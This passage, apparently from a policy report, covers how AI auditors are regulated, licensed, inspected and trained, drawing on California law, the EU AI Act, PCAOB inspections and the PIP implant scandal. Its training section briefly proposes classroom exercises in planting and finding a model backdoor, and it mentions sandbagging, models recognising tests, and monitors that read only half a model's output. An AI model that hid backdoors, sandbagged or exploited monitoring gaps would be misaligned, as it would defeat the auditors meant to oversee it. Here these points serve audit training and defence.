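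The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. Developers have to test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act itself doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

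The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, goes somewhat further. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable when so few people can do the work, but a developer might also fail to find an evaluator because it offered poor terms. Developers send a report on each model, including any available outside evaluations, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the public may see only a summary.

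An outside evaluator under the code doesn't have to check whether the company followed its framework, or sign a conclusion on compliance. The code also asks companies to give their boards outside assurance about how they manage risk, but only "as appropriate". That assurance would be closer to an audit. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

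The Commission can demand access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on evaluators chosen by the developer. These experts have no reason to please the developer, but the Commission decides when to use this power, so a developer could go for years without such a review. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

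## Who licenses and checks the auditors

Laws that require audits achieve little if the auditors are careless or dishonest. A firm could, for example, approve the bank's loan model without ever opening the decision log. So far, almost nobody checks AI auditors. Other fields hold auditors to account in four main ways: registration, accreditation, public inspection of completed audits, and legal liability.

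| Method | How the bad audit might come to light | Who acts | Worst consequence for the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Someone complains | State agency | Removal from the register, and so from the market |
| Accreditation | An assessor reviews the firm's procedures and watches some of its audits | Accreditation body | Loss of accredited status |
| Inspection | An inspector opens the file and finds no sign of the log | Public regulator | A published finding, a fine or a ban |
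| Liability | Someone loses money or gets hurt, and sues | Court | Damages |

### Registration in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both, although they would prefer federal standards, according to MLex (2026).

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the first law, Chapter 178 of that year's statutes. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2029 to open a public register of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. In the 2025 draft, the term meant only audits that a state law required, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) noted that no such requirement yet existed. The final wording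 seems to include voluntary audits. A firm that checks whether a frontier developer follows its published framework would probably have to register, because California law requires the developer to follow it, but a group that only measures what a model can do probably would not.

To register, a firm pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits its operating procedure, which must refer to the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law does not require the firm to pass an exam or submit a past audit, and the agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

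California could have a long register of auditors and still have too few, because some registered firms may not do audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, has 1,444 registered firms, but 863 of them (60%) do none of the audits it oversees, according to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

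AB 1405 is more demanding about auditors' conduct. The audit report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. The firm must keep its evidence for ten years, and its audit team must collectively have the necessary skills. The firm may not audit a system it helped design or operate, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the auditee in the matters under audit.

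The 2025 draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. A lead auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the developer a few days later, which a cooling-off period is meant to prevent.

#### Complaints and whistleblowers

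Anyone will be able to use the agency's website to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may then investigate, remove the firm from the register, and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement body. It must first give the firm notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own and does not provide for routine checks.

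Enforcement will therefore depend on complaints, as it did for New York City's hiring law, and complaints may be rare. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the auditee, but does not require either of them to publish it. If the auditor was too lenient, neither has a reason to complain. The people most likely to object are the audit firm's staff. Under AB 1405, the firm may not stop them from reporting violations to the agency, the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate if they do. Industry groups told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that overlapping rules would cause confusion. They may be right, but because the scheme has no inspectors, employees need to know they can report violations. The clause doesn't cover the auditee's staff, who may know about problems the auditor never saw.

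#### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants must register too, but they count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, and their own rules on independence are older and more detailed. But the Board's experience is with accounts, not AI models. If an accounting firm and a specialist AI firm missed the same flaw in a fraud-detection model, different bodies would judge them, perhaps by different standards.

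The Business Software Alliance opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources. All three gaps were real in 2025, but the lack of conduct rules is a reason to pass a law that sets them. It is a better argument against requiring companies to buy audits, which AB 1405 doesn't do.

### Designation and licensing

California's other new law creates a voluntary status above registration. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out how the same agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish what applicants have to submit and how it will judge them. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and propose benchmarks and methods. IVOs may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

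The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover, among other things, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

Losing its designation may be a mild penalty for an IVO, since no company has to hire one. The firm could apparently keep selling covered audits as an ordinary registered auditor, unless the agency removed it from that register too. Letting each applicant propose its own methods makes sense while the science is changing quickly, but it could let a developer pick the IVO with the easiest tests. The agency must convene working groups on standards, which could make the tests more alike. The groups must include engineers from competing AI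 companies, who know the technology but work for companies likely to be audited.

Virginia considered going further with HB 797, which began in January 2026 as a bill to have the state's information technology agency license IVOs, with help from an advisory board (VPAP, 2026). The version that passed only orders a study by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The commission has to examine whether licensing is feasible only if it first recommends using IVOs. A companion act, the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*, set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report. Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, suggests in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that legislators could be considering a licensing bill in early 2027. Such a bill would improve on California's register if it made auditors prove their competence before their first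 audit.

### Accreditation

A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, hires a certification body such as BSI. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. BSI (2026) announced in March that American, British and Dutch bodies had accredited it for this standard. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* describes this process as the source of confidence in the whole system. Since January 2026 a single international body, Global ACI, has managed the agreements by which countries recognise each other's accreditation, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

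ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add AI-specific rules to the general ones for certification bodies. The American accreditation body includes it among its requirements in ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*. The standard's final draft, also from ISO (2025), has four demands that matter most here:

- **No consulting.** A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may teach public courses, as long as they contain only generic information that anyone can get.
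- **No internal audits for clients.** A body can't avoid this ban by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment".
- **Competence.** The body must define what its staff need to know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. One person needn't know everything, but the team must. Those who select the team and those who review its report need suitable knowledge as well.
- **Insurance.** The body must have cover, or an alternative, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

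A compulsory annex covers how long an audit should take. The draft starts from the number of people who work on the client's AI, then adjusts for other factors. This should make it harder to win clients by offering a quick, cheap audit, as some auditors in Gujarat evidently did.

If a certification body breaks these rules, the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. But certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so the certification body could keep selling certificates without accreditation, and a customer might not notice that the accreditation mark is missing. The problem of who pays also recurs in accreditation, because the company pays the certification body, which pays the accreditation body. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006 regulates who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor's tools share a model with the client's.

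### Notified bodies and the PIP scandal

Where EU law requires outside approval of a product, governments supervise the certifiers more directly. Under the AI Act, each member state has a notifying authority that designates these certifiers, called notified bodies. An applicant has to show that it is competent, insured and independent of the companies it will assess, usually by submitting an accreditation certificate. The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it relies on other evidence.

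The authority keeps monitoring the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence, and can remove the designation if the member state fails to act. Losing a designation is a stronger penalty than losing voluntary accreditation, because the body can no longer issue the approvals that the law requires.

Medical devices show how such a system can fail. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It always gave notice, and PIP hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not examine the business records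 or have any implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants.

A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might be unsafe. She lost her case in Germany. French courts disagreed with one another for years, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland negligent towards a large group of women.

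An assessor who checked only whether TÜV Rheinland followed the usual procedure might have approved its work, because that procedure was too weak to catch a company that lied. The EU has since tightened its rules. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess notified bodies for medical devices, and those bodies must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

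The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires notified bodies to periodically audit the makers of the systems they approve, but it doesn't expressly require surprise visits. Medical devices that contain AI remain subject to the stricter medical rules. The maker of a face-recognition system could deceive an auditor more easily than PIP did, because a software company can switch versions in seconds, while PIP had to move drums of silicone. A notified body should therefore take some samples from systems customers already use. The nearest equivalent to PIP's invoices would be the bills for computing power and data.

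### Inspecting completed audits

Enron's collapse led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Every year the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, mostly those that look risky plus a few at random, and examine parts of the files. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. If the evidence fell seriously short, they record a "Part I.A" deficiency. This means the auditor hadn't done enough to know that the company's accounts were right, though they may have been.

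The firm gets a draft of the report and has 30 days to challenge it. It can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the findings before publication. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them, as it did for two earlier reports in September (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but their clients may not hear about a serious weakness for a year.

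Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits that had Part I.A deficiencies:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

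These are established firms with detailed standards and a century of practice, yet in 2023 inspectors found faults in about a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined. In 2025 they found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms that they examined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so these rates don't apply to all of a firm's work. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, adds that the findings were never meant as a full assessment of a firm. Still, AI auditors have newer methods and no inspectors, so they probably make at least as many mistakes.

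#### Whether the improvement is real

The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions the results, estimating a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the combined fall. It calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year.

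The sceptical explanation is that the inspectors' superiors became more lenient. The SEC under President Trump replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. The four firms' reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The blog suggests that the board may have removed some of the staff's findings after firms challenged them.

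The evidence for this is circumstantial. The rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so a rate near 8% could be accurate. Choosing riskier or safer audits to inspect could also change the rate. But the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' challenges confidential, so outsiders can't compare what the inspectors wrote with what the board published. Penalties have also fallen. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and about $17.6 million in fines, half the previous total. Any inspector of AI audits would need a secure budget and would have to publish how many findings its leaders removed, and why.

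#### Who could inspect AI audits

New York's State Comptroller has already done something similar for hiring tools, and public auditors could do it for other ordinary systems. They would need the underlying records as well as the published summaries so they could recalculate the results.

Frontier audits need an inspector with rarer skills. Accounting regulators know how to read an audit file and discipline a firm, but few of their staff could judge a test for hidden misalignment, and many AI auditors aren't accountants. A government institute such as AISI could rerun the tests, but it can't punish an audit firm and needs developers' cooperation for much of its other work. The US Commerce Department would be the obvious inspector if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, since it would license IVOs. The best inspector would probably be a regulator with legal powers that borrows technical staff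 from a testing institute.

Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the inspector could examine every audit instead of a sample. A yearly deficiency rate would mean little with so few audits, since one bad audit out of six would move it by 17 percentage points. Detailed findings on each audit would be more useful. An inspector with full access could also read the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment and report whether it supports the conclusion.

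None of this works if the file is empty, and the Illinois limits on auditors' notes and copies make that more likely. The developer could solve this by storing a sealed copy of everything the auditor relied on and opening it only to the inspector.

#### Checking the auditors' own tools

Auditors increasingly use AI themselves, and inspectors should check whether it helps. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, some of which include AI. It found that all six test whether a tool works as intended before using it, but only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations during approval. Others relied on training and guidance to explain them.

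Scottish Financial News' *FRC* reported that none of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected the quality of their audits. They mostly tracked how often staff used them. Hundreds of teams could use a tool every week without the usage figures showing that it missed fraud a junior auditor would have caught. The FRC found that the firms couldn't tell whether the tools had made audits worse, and it did not itself find that they had. Some firms were working on ways to measure the effect.

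A firm could test whether a tool helps its auditors by planting known errors. It might add 40 false invoices to a set of old records and give the set to ten teams with the tool and ten without. If the teams with the tool found an average of 31 and the others found 24, the firm would have some evidence that the tool helps, at least with that kind of error. AI auditors could do the same with models that have known hidden faults, like the 56 in AuditBench.

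### Who can sue an AI auditor

Registration, accreditation and inspection can punish an auditor, but they don't compensate anyone. For that, an injured person usually has to sue.

A developer that paid for an audit has the simplest case against the auditor because the two have a contract. It could sue if the auditor never ran the tests it reported. It would probably recover little if it had misled the auditor, and the contract may limit damages to a multiple of the fee.

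People who relied on the report but had no contract with the auditor find it harder to recover their losses. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover from auditors who had negligently approved a borrower's accounts, fearing that auditors would otherwise face unlimited claims from strangers. Britain's House of Lords took a similar view in 1990, when a company sued the auditors of a business it had bought. Many American states are more generous to readers if the auditor knew they would rely on the report. A bank that bought an AI model would therefore have a better claim if the supplier's auditor had addressed the report to it than if it had found the report online.

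Job applicants rejected by a biased tool are worse off still. They probably never read the audit, so they can't claim they relied on it. They would normally sue the employer under discrimination law and use the audit as evidence.

Courts are often more willing to hold a certifier responsible for physical injury. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in a new pair of shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A patient injured by certified diagnostic software might make a similar argument. The patient would still have to prove that the auditor was careless and that a careful audit would have prevented the injury. This is hard to prove for frontier models because experts haven't agreed on what a careful audit includes.

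Even a successful claim may be worth little. If a firm has $20 million in assets and insurance, it can lose no more than that, whether the model it approved causes $50 million of damage or $10 billion. The insurance rule in ISO/IEC 42006 helps somewhat, but in the final draft the cover is for breaches of the management standard, not product liability, so someone injured by a certified company's AI might get nothing from it. Very high insurance requirements would drive small specialist firms out of the market and leave the work to large accounting firms that may know less about AI.

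### Legal protection for audited companies

A company that passes an audit may want protection from lawsuits in return. Such protection, often called a safe harbour, is separate from the protection that the FRONTIER Act would give to IVOs themselves. SB 813, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) attributes to the non-profit Fathom, went through three versions of the idea:

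1. In March 2025 the bill gave companies civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a state-approved private body had certified, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains.
2. A later version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still win, but would have to disprove it.
3. Under the law that Newsom signed, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The judge or jury decides how much it counts.

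The case for protection is that without it, voluntary audits carry a legal risk, because a claimant's best evidence could be the auditor's list of faults, which a company that was never audited doesn't have. Some companies, including careful ones, will therefore avoid audits. A safe harbour gives them a reason to take part and to meet standards that private experts can update faster than legislators can.

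But immunity would also make a certificate very valuable. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion in damages. Immunity from those claims would be worth about $100 million a year, perhaps a hundred times the cost of an AAL-2 audit. The developer would have a strong reason to choose the certifier most likely to approve it. If the certifier was wrong, the injured person would bear the loss. Once certified, the developer would also have less reason to fix dangers the standard doesn't cover.

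A presumption of reasonable care is less drastic, but it puts the burden of proof on the person with the least access to the evidence. California's final rule avoids both problems, though it gives companies little certainty in exchange for an audit. A compromise would be to grant the presumption only for risks and model versions the audit covered, and only if the developer showed the auditor everything relevant. To decide whether a developer qualified, a court would need a complete record of what the auditor asked for and received.

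## What training for AI auditors has to cover

Illinois will require auditors of frontier developers to have "demonstrated competence", and California will require the members of an audit team to have the necessary skills between them. Neither law specifies which skills auditors need. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of a general auditing standard known as ISO 19011, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". By that definition, someone who has read about sampling but lets the auditee choose the sample isn't competent. A curriculum should therefore start from what auditors have to do and work back to what they need to learn.

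ISO 19011 is written mainly for organisations that audit themselves or their suppliers. The draft of the 2026 edition allows other uses if people consider what specific competence the audit needs. The main changes in the final version, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), concern remote auditing, so a course for AI auditors has to add its own material on AI.

| Task | What an unprepared auditor might do | Subject to teach |
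| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the client | Audit a tool that a colleague helped design | Ethics |
| Fix the scope and criteria | Accept the company's view of which laws apply | Law and standards |
| Decide where failures are likely | Examine the model but not how staff use it | How AI systems fail; the setting of use |
| Collect evidence | Let the company pick the sample | Audit method |
| Test the system | Treat 300 clean trials as proof of safety | Test design and statistics |
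| Examine a frontier developer | Assume that a model behaves as well in use as in tests | Safety and security of frontier models |
| Read thousands of documents | Rely on an AI summary that leaves out the worst one | Use of AI tools |
| Sign the conclusion | Write "safe" when the evidence supports only "compliant" | Writing conclusions |

### Audit method

Trainees have to learn to decide, before seeing any results, how large an error would be material. They then have to be able to choose a sample, judge how far to trust each piece of evidence, and keep working papers, which are the auditor's own record of the checks and their results.

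It is easy to test how well candidates write working papers. One candidate audits a practice file, and a second has to reach a conclusion from the first one's papers alone. The papers fail if the second candidate can't tell which records the first one opened. Examiners can also give ten candidates the same file and compare their conclusions, since ISO expects auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

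Scepticism is harder to examine because candidates tend to suspect everything during an exam. Examiners can help counter this by hiding the problem in something reassuring. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements that would suit such a test. The company that took fingerprints of public web pages found 298 that had changed between visits, but 294 of those were exactly as long as before. A control that compared only the lengths would have detected four changes. An examiner could give candidates that control's report, with the four changes neatly documented, and see who asks how the control detects a change.

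### How AI systems are built and fail

An auditor should be able to trace a decision back through the user, the software, the filters and the model to the training data, and know what can go wrong at each point. Verma and colleagues report that poor labelling and undocumented irregularities are common in training data, especially data bought from outside suppliers.

An examiner can test whether candidates know how to investigate a fault by describing one and asking them to name, for each possible cause, one record or test that would distinguish it from the others. Suppose a hospital's software misses fractures in children. The training data may have included few children, or the people who labelled the X-rays may have missed the same fractures. An update may have started to shrink small images. Or the supplier may have built the tool only for adults, and the hospital may not have noticed.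 Candidates who answer only "biased data" haven't shown that they could investigate the fault.

All auditors would benefit from training a small model and watching it fail, though few need to be able to build a large one. Half a class could give a model a backdoor like the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, and the other half could look for it, first by questioning the model and then by examining its training data. Students who have failed to find a fault they know is there will probably be more careful about what they sign.

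### Test design and statistics

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect a test's construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and its ecological validity, meaning that its conditions resemble real use. A learner should be able to find a flaw of either kind in someone else's test, including one from a respected source. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

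#### Three hundred trials without a failure

One classroom exercise covers much of the statistics an auditor needs. A retailer's AI agent answers a million customer messages a day and can issue refunds. In 300 independent trials, it has issued no wrong refunds. Students have to work out what statement about the agent an auditor could sign based on those trials.

If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of messages, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper bound, students look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

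(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but at a million messages a day it means 10,000 wrong refunds. If each is worth $20, the retailer loses $200,000 a day. Students should then work out how easily the test could have missed lower rates:

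| True failure rate | Wrong refunds a day | Chance of a clean result in 300 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.97% |

An agent that makes a thousand mistakes a day would pass this test about three times out of four. To support a claim of at most one wrong refund a day, the auditor would need about three million clean trials. At two minutes each, checking them by hand would take 100,000 hours. A good student will then suggest other evidence, such as a test of whether the retailer's software blocks refunds for orders that don't exist.

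The auditor may still sign a conclusion. If the criterion is a failure rate below 1%, the agent narrowly meets it at 95% confidence. Whether 1% was a sensible criterion is a question of materiality, and the answer would be different if the agent had given wrong opening hours instead of wrong refunds.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that the same system may run on different data, in different workflows and with different amounts of human oversight. The teacher can now change the facts, one at a time:

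- All the test messages were in English, but a fifth of customers write in Spanish. If the agent fails on 5% of Spanish messages, it makes 10,000 mistakes a day that the test had no chance of finding.
- The 300 trials were 30 messages, each reworded ten times. If the agent handles all ten versions alike, the auditor really has 30 trials, and the bound rises to almost 10%.
- The developer ran ten sets of 300 and showed the auditor a clean one. With a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten sets is clean.
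- Some customers are thieves. A thief who finds one wording that works will send it again and again, so a failure rate for ordinary messages gives no limit on the losses.

More trials of the same kind would not fix the first problem or the last. The auditor has to add Spanish messages and deliberate attacks, or leave both out of the conclusion and tell readers so. A model answer might read:

> In 300 independent trials, drawn at random from English messages that customers sent in October, version 4 of the agent issued no wrong refunds. We are 95% confident that it issues wrong refunds on fewer than 1% of such messages. At a million messages a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 wrong refunds. We did not test other languages or attempts to deceive the agent.

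A student who writes "the agent is 99% safe" should fail.

### Safety and security of frontier models

Auditing a frontier developer requires skills that auditing the refund agent doesn't. Auditors have to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary conversation, check for sandbagging, and judge whether someone could steal the weights. They also have to distinguish evidence that a model *can* do something from evidence that it *won't*. Evidence that it won't is weaker if the model may have recognised the test.

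Examiners could give candidates two days and a fixed computing budget to bring out a suppressed ability in a model. To test how well candidates judge evidence, examiners could give them a safety case with one flawed step. The flaw might be a claim that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, when the monitors read only half of what the model writes.

Auditors who hold a developer's secrets are targets for spies. During the exercise, an examiner could pose as a colleague and email candidates a plausible request for the model's test results. Anyone who replied without checking the sender would fail the security part, however good the rest of their work was.

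### Law, standards and the setting of use

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), based on interviews with people who work in AI assurance, quotes one interviewee who wants people who can "turn legal requirements into technical specifications". An exam can test this skill. Candidates get a phrase from a statute, such as "appropriate human oversight", and a description of a system. They write a testable criterion and name the evidence it requires. Other candidates then apply the criterion to the system. If half of them pass the system and half fail it, the criterion was too vague.

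The exam should be open-book, because memorised law goes out of date. An auditor who learned in 2025 that most of the EU's high-risk rules would apply from August 2026 would now have the date for hiring tools wrong by more than a year. Being able to find the current rule and tell whether it covers the client is more important than remembering it.

Auditors also need to know the setting in which a system is used, and this knowledge is harder to look up. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government found that auditors must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that every audit role needs specialist knowledge of the sector. For example, a tool that screens tenants might mark down anyone whose landlord has ever gone to court to evict them. A data scientist might find that the tool predicts missed rent fairly well, while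 a housing adviser would ask whether the records include cases that the tenant won. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argues that someone who has studied how bias works in housing markets may be well equipped to design the fairness test.

A practical exercise tests observation and interviewing better than a written exam does. Candidates could watch a letting agent use a tenant-screening tool for an hour, compare what they saw with the written procedure, and interview an actor playing a rejected applicant. The examiner would give the actor one important fact to mention only if the candidate asks.

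### Ethics, confidentiality and writing

Under the principles in ISO's draft, auditors should take on only work they are competent to do, and should report significant obstacles and any unresolved disagreement with the auditee. Most candidates would agree with these rules in an exam, so examiners need cases in which the rules are hard to follow. In one such case, the developer's head of safety mentions a well-paid job halfway through the audit. In another, the most important finding can't be explained without revealing a trade secret, and the candidate has to write a public version that protects the secret without understating the finding.

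Examiners can test a candidate's writing on the people it is for. For example, they could give the conclusion of a candidate's audit report to ten advisers at a debt charity and ask what each would tell a borrower. If four of the advisers think the loan model is fair, when the audit checked only that the bank had kept its records, the candidate has to rewrite the conclusion. This takes longer than marking an essay, but an audit report that readers misunderstand can do more harm than no report.

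### The use of AI tools

AI tools let an auditor check every document instead of a sample, so nobody should qualify without learning to use them. Auditors also need the harder skill of judging how far to trust a tool's answer. For example, the auditor of the refund agent might use an AI model to mark the 300 trials. If that model catches only half of all wrong refunds and finds none, the upper bound on the rate of wrong refunds is about 2%, not 1%. The auditor can make that correction only after measuring how often the model misses a wrong refund.

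Adding more AI markers helps less than students expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling, in which *n* markers whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten markers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. A person who repeats an important check by hand shares no model or software with the system under audit, although people and AI systems may still find the same cases difficult.

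Auditors will rely on some tools to report evidence they aren't allowed to read themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for a developer to share directly. An auditor who accepts this arrangement needs a way to check the summaries, perhaps by having a trusted person add a few known facts to the material and checking whether they appear in the summary. In an exam, candidates could get 200 pages and an AI summary with one invented finding and one serious omission. The omission is the better test because the summary contains no clue to it.

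### Why a written exam isn't enough

Written exams are a sensible first filter because they are cheap, test all candidates the same way and can cover all eight subjects in an afternoon. But PIP's auditors could probably have passed an exam on quality systems, and they still missed the breast implant fraud. An exam can't show whether an auditor will ask for the invoices when the managing director is charming and time is short. Current AI models could also answer most multiple-choice papers, so an unsupervised online exam may not show that the candidate knows the material.

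The 2018 edition of ISO 19011 recommended evaluating auditors by at least two of six methods: reviewing their records, collecting feedback, interviewing them, observing them, testing them and reviewing their finished audits. It also called for trainees to gain experience under a competent auditor. The draft of the current edition lets audit teams include auditors-in-training.

On supervised audits, trainees learn skills that a classroom can't teach, such as how to keep pressing for a document that hasn't been provided. But they also learn their supervisor's bad habits. A trainee pollution auditor in Gujarat before the reform might have learned to report false readings just under the legal limit. Training people on frontier audits is also difficult because there are few of them and developers may not want trainees to see their secrets. Trainees could start by auditing hiring tools and loan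 models under supervision, where a leak would matter less, and move to frontier developers later.

Exercises with planted faults avoid the problem of bad supervisors because the examiner knows the right answers. The examiner might build a practice company with a year of logs, minutes and emails, a working model and staff played by actors, then hide ten faults in it. For example, the safety committee's approval might be dated two days before the test results, or 30 complaints in the inbox might be missing from the register. Some parts of the company should have no faults, so that candidates who object to everything lose marks. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly want audit reports to include the auditor's false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, where someone has measured them.

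One such exercise doesn't measure a person's skill precisely. If a candidate finds eight of ten faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 44% to 97%. Finding 40 of 50 over several exercises narrows it to 66% to 90%. Examiners can also plant only faults they have thought of. Candidates search harder when they know there is something to find, so a few exercises should contain no faults.

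#### Staying competent

Competence in AI auditing needs rechecking more often than in most fields because new systems can quickly make an auditor's knowledge outdated. AutoGPT, for example, took only months to make false part of what an auditor would have learned in 2022. The IECEx certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres already evaluates auditors before accepting them, keeps evaluating their performance and, if it falls short, sends them for further development (IECEx, 2017).

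Much of the learning in AI assurance is less organised than that. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, a practitioner named Miller describes it as "all self-driven, self-paced learning". Miller learns from standards, individual experts and product demonstrations by companies that sell compliance software. Those companies have little reason to explain what their products miss, so an auditor who relies on their demonstrations may learn to look only for what the software can find. A yearly exercise in finding planted faults, including at least one kind discovered since the previous exercise, would be better evidence that an auditor has kept up than the yearly hours of study that professions often require.

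### What each auditor needs and what a team can share

The practitioners the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed named three essential areas of knowledge: technical fluency, law and policy, and risk management. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists who know a little of each. SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, also treats AI assurance as a set of coordinated responsibilities rather than one job.

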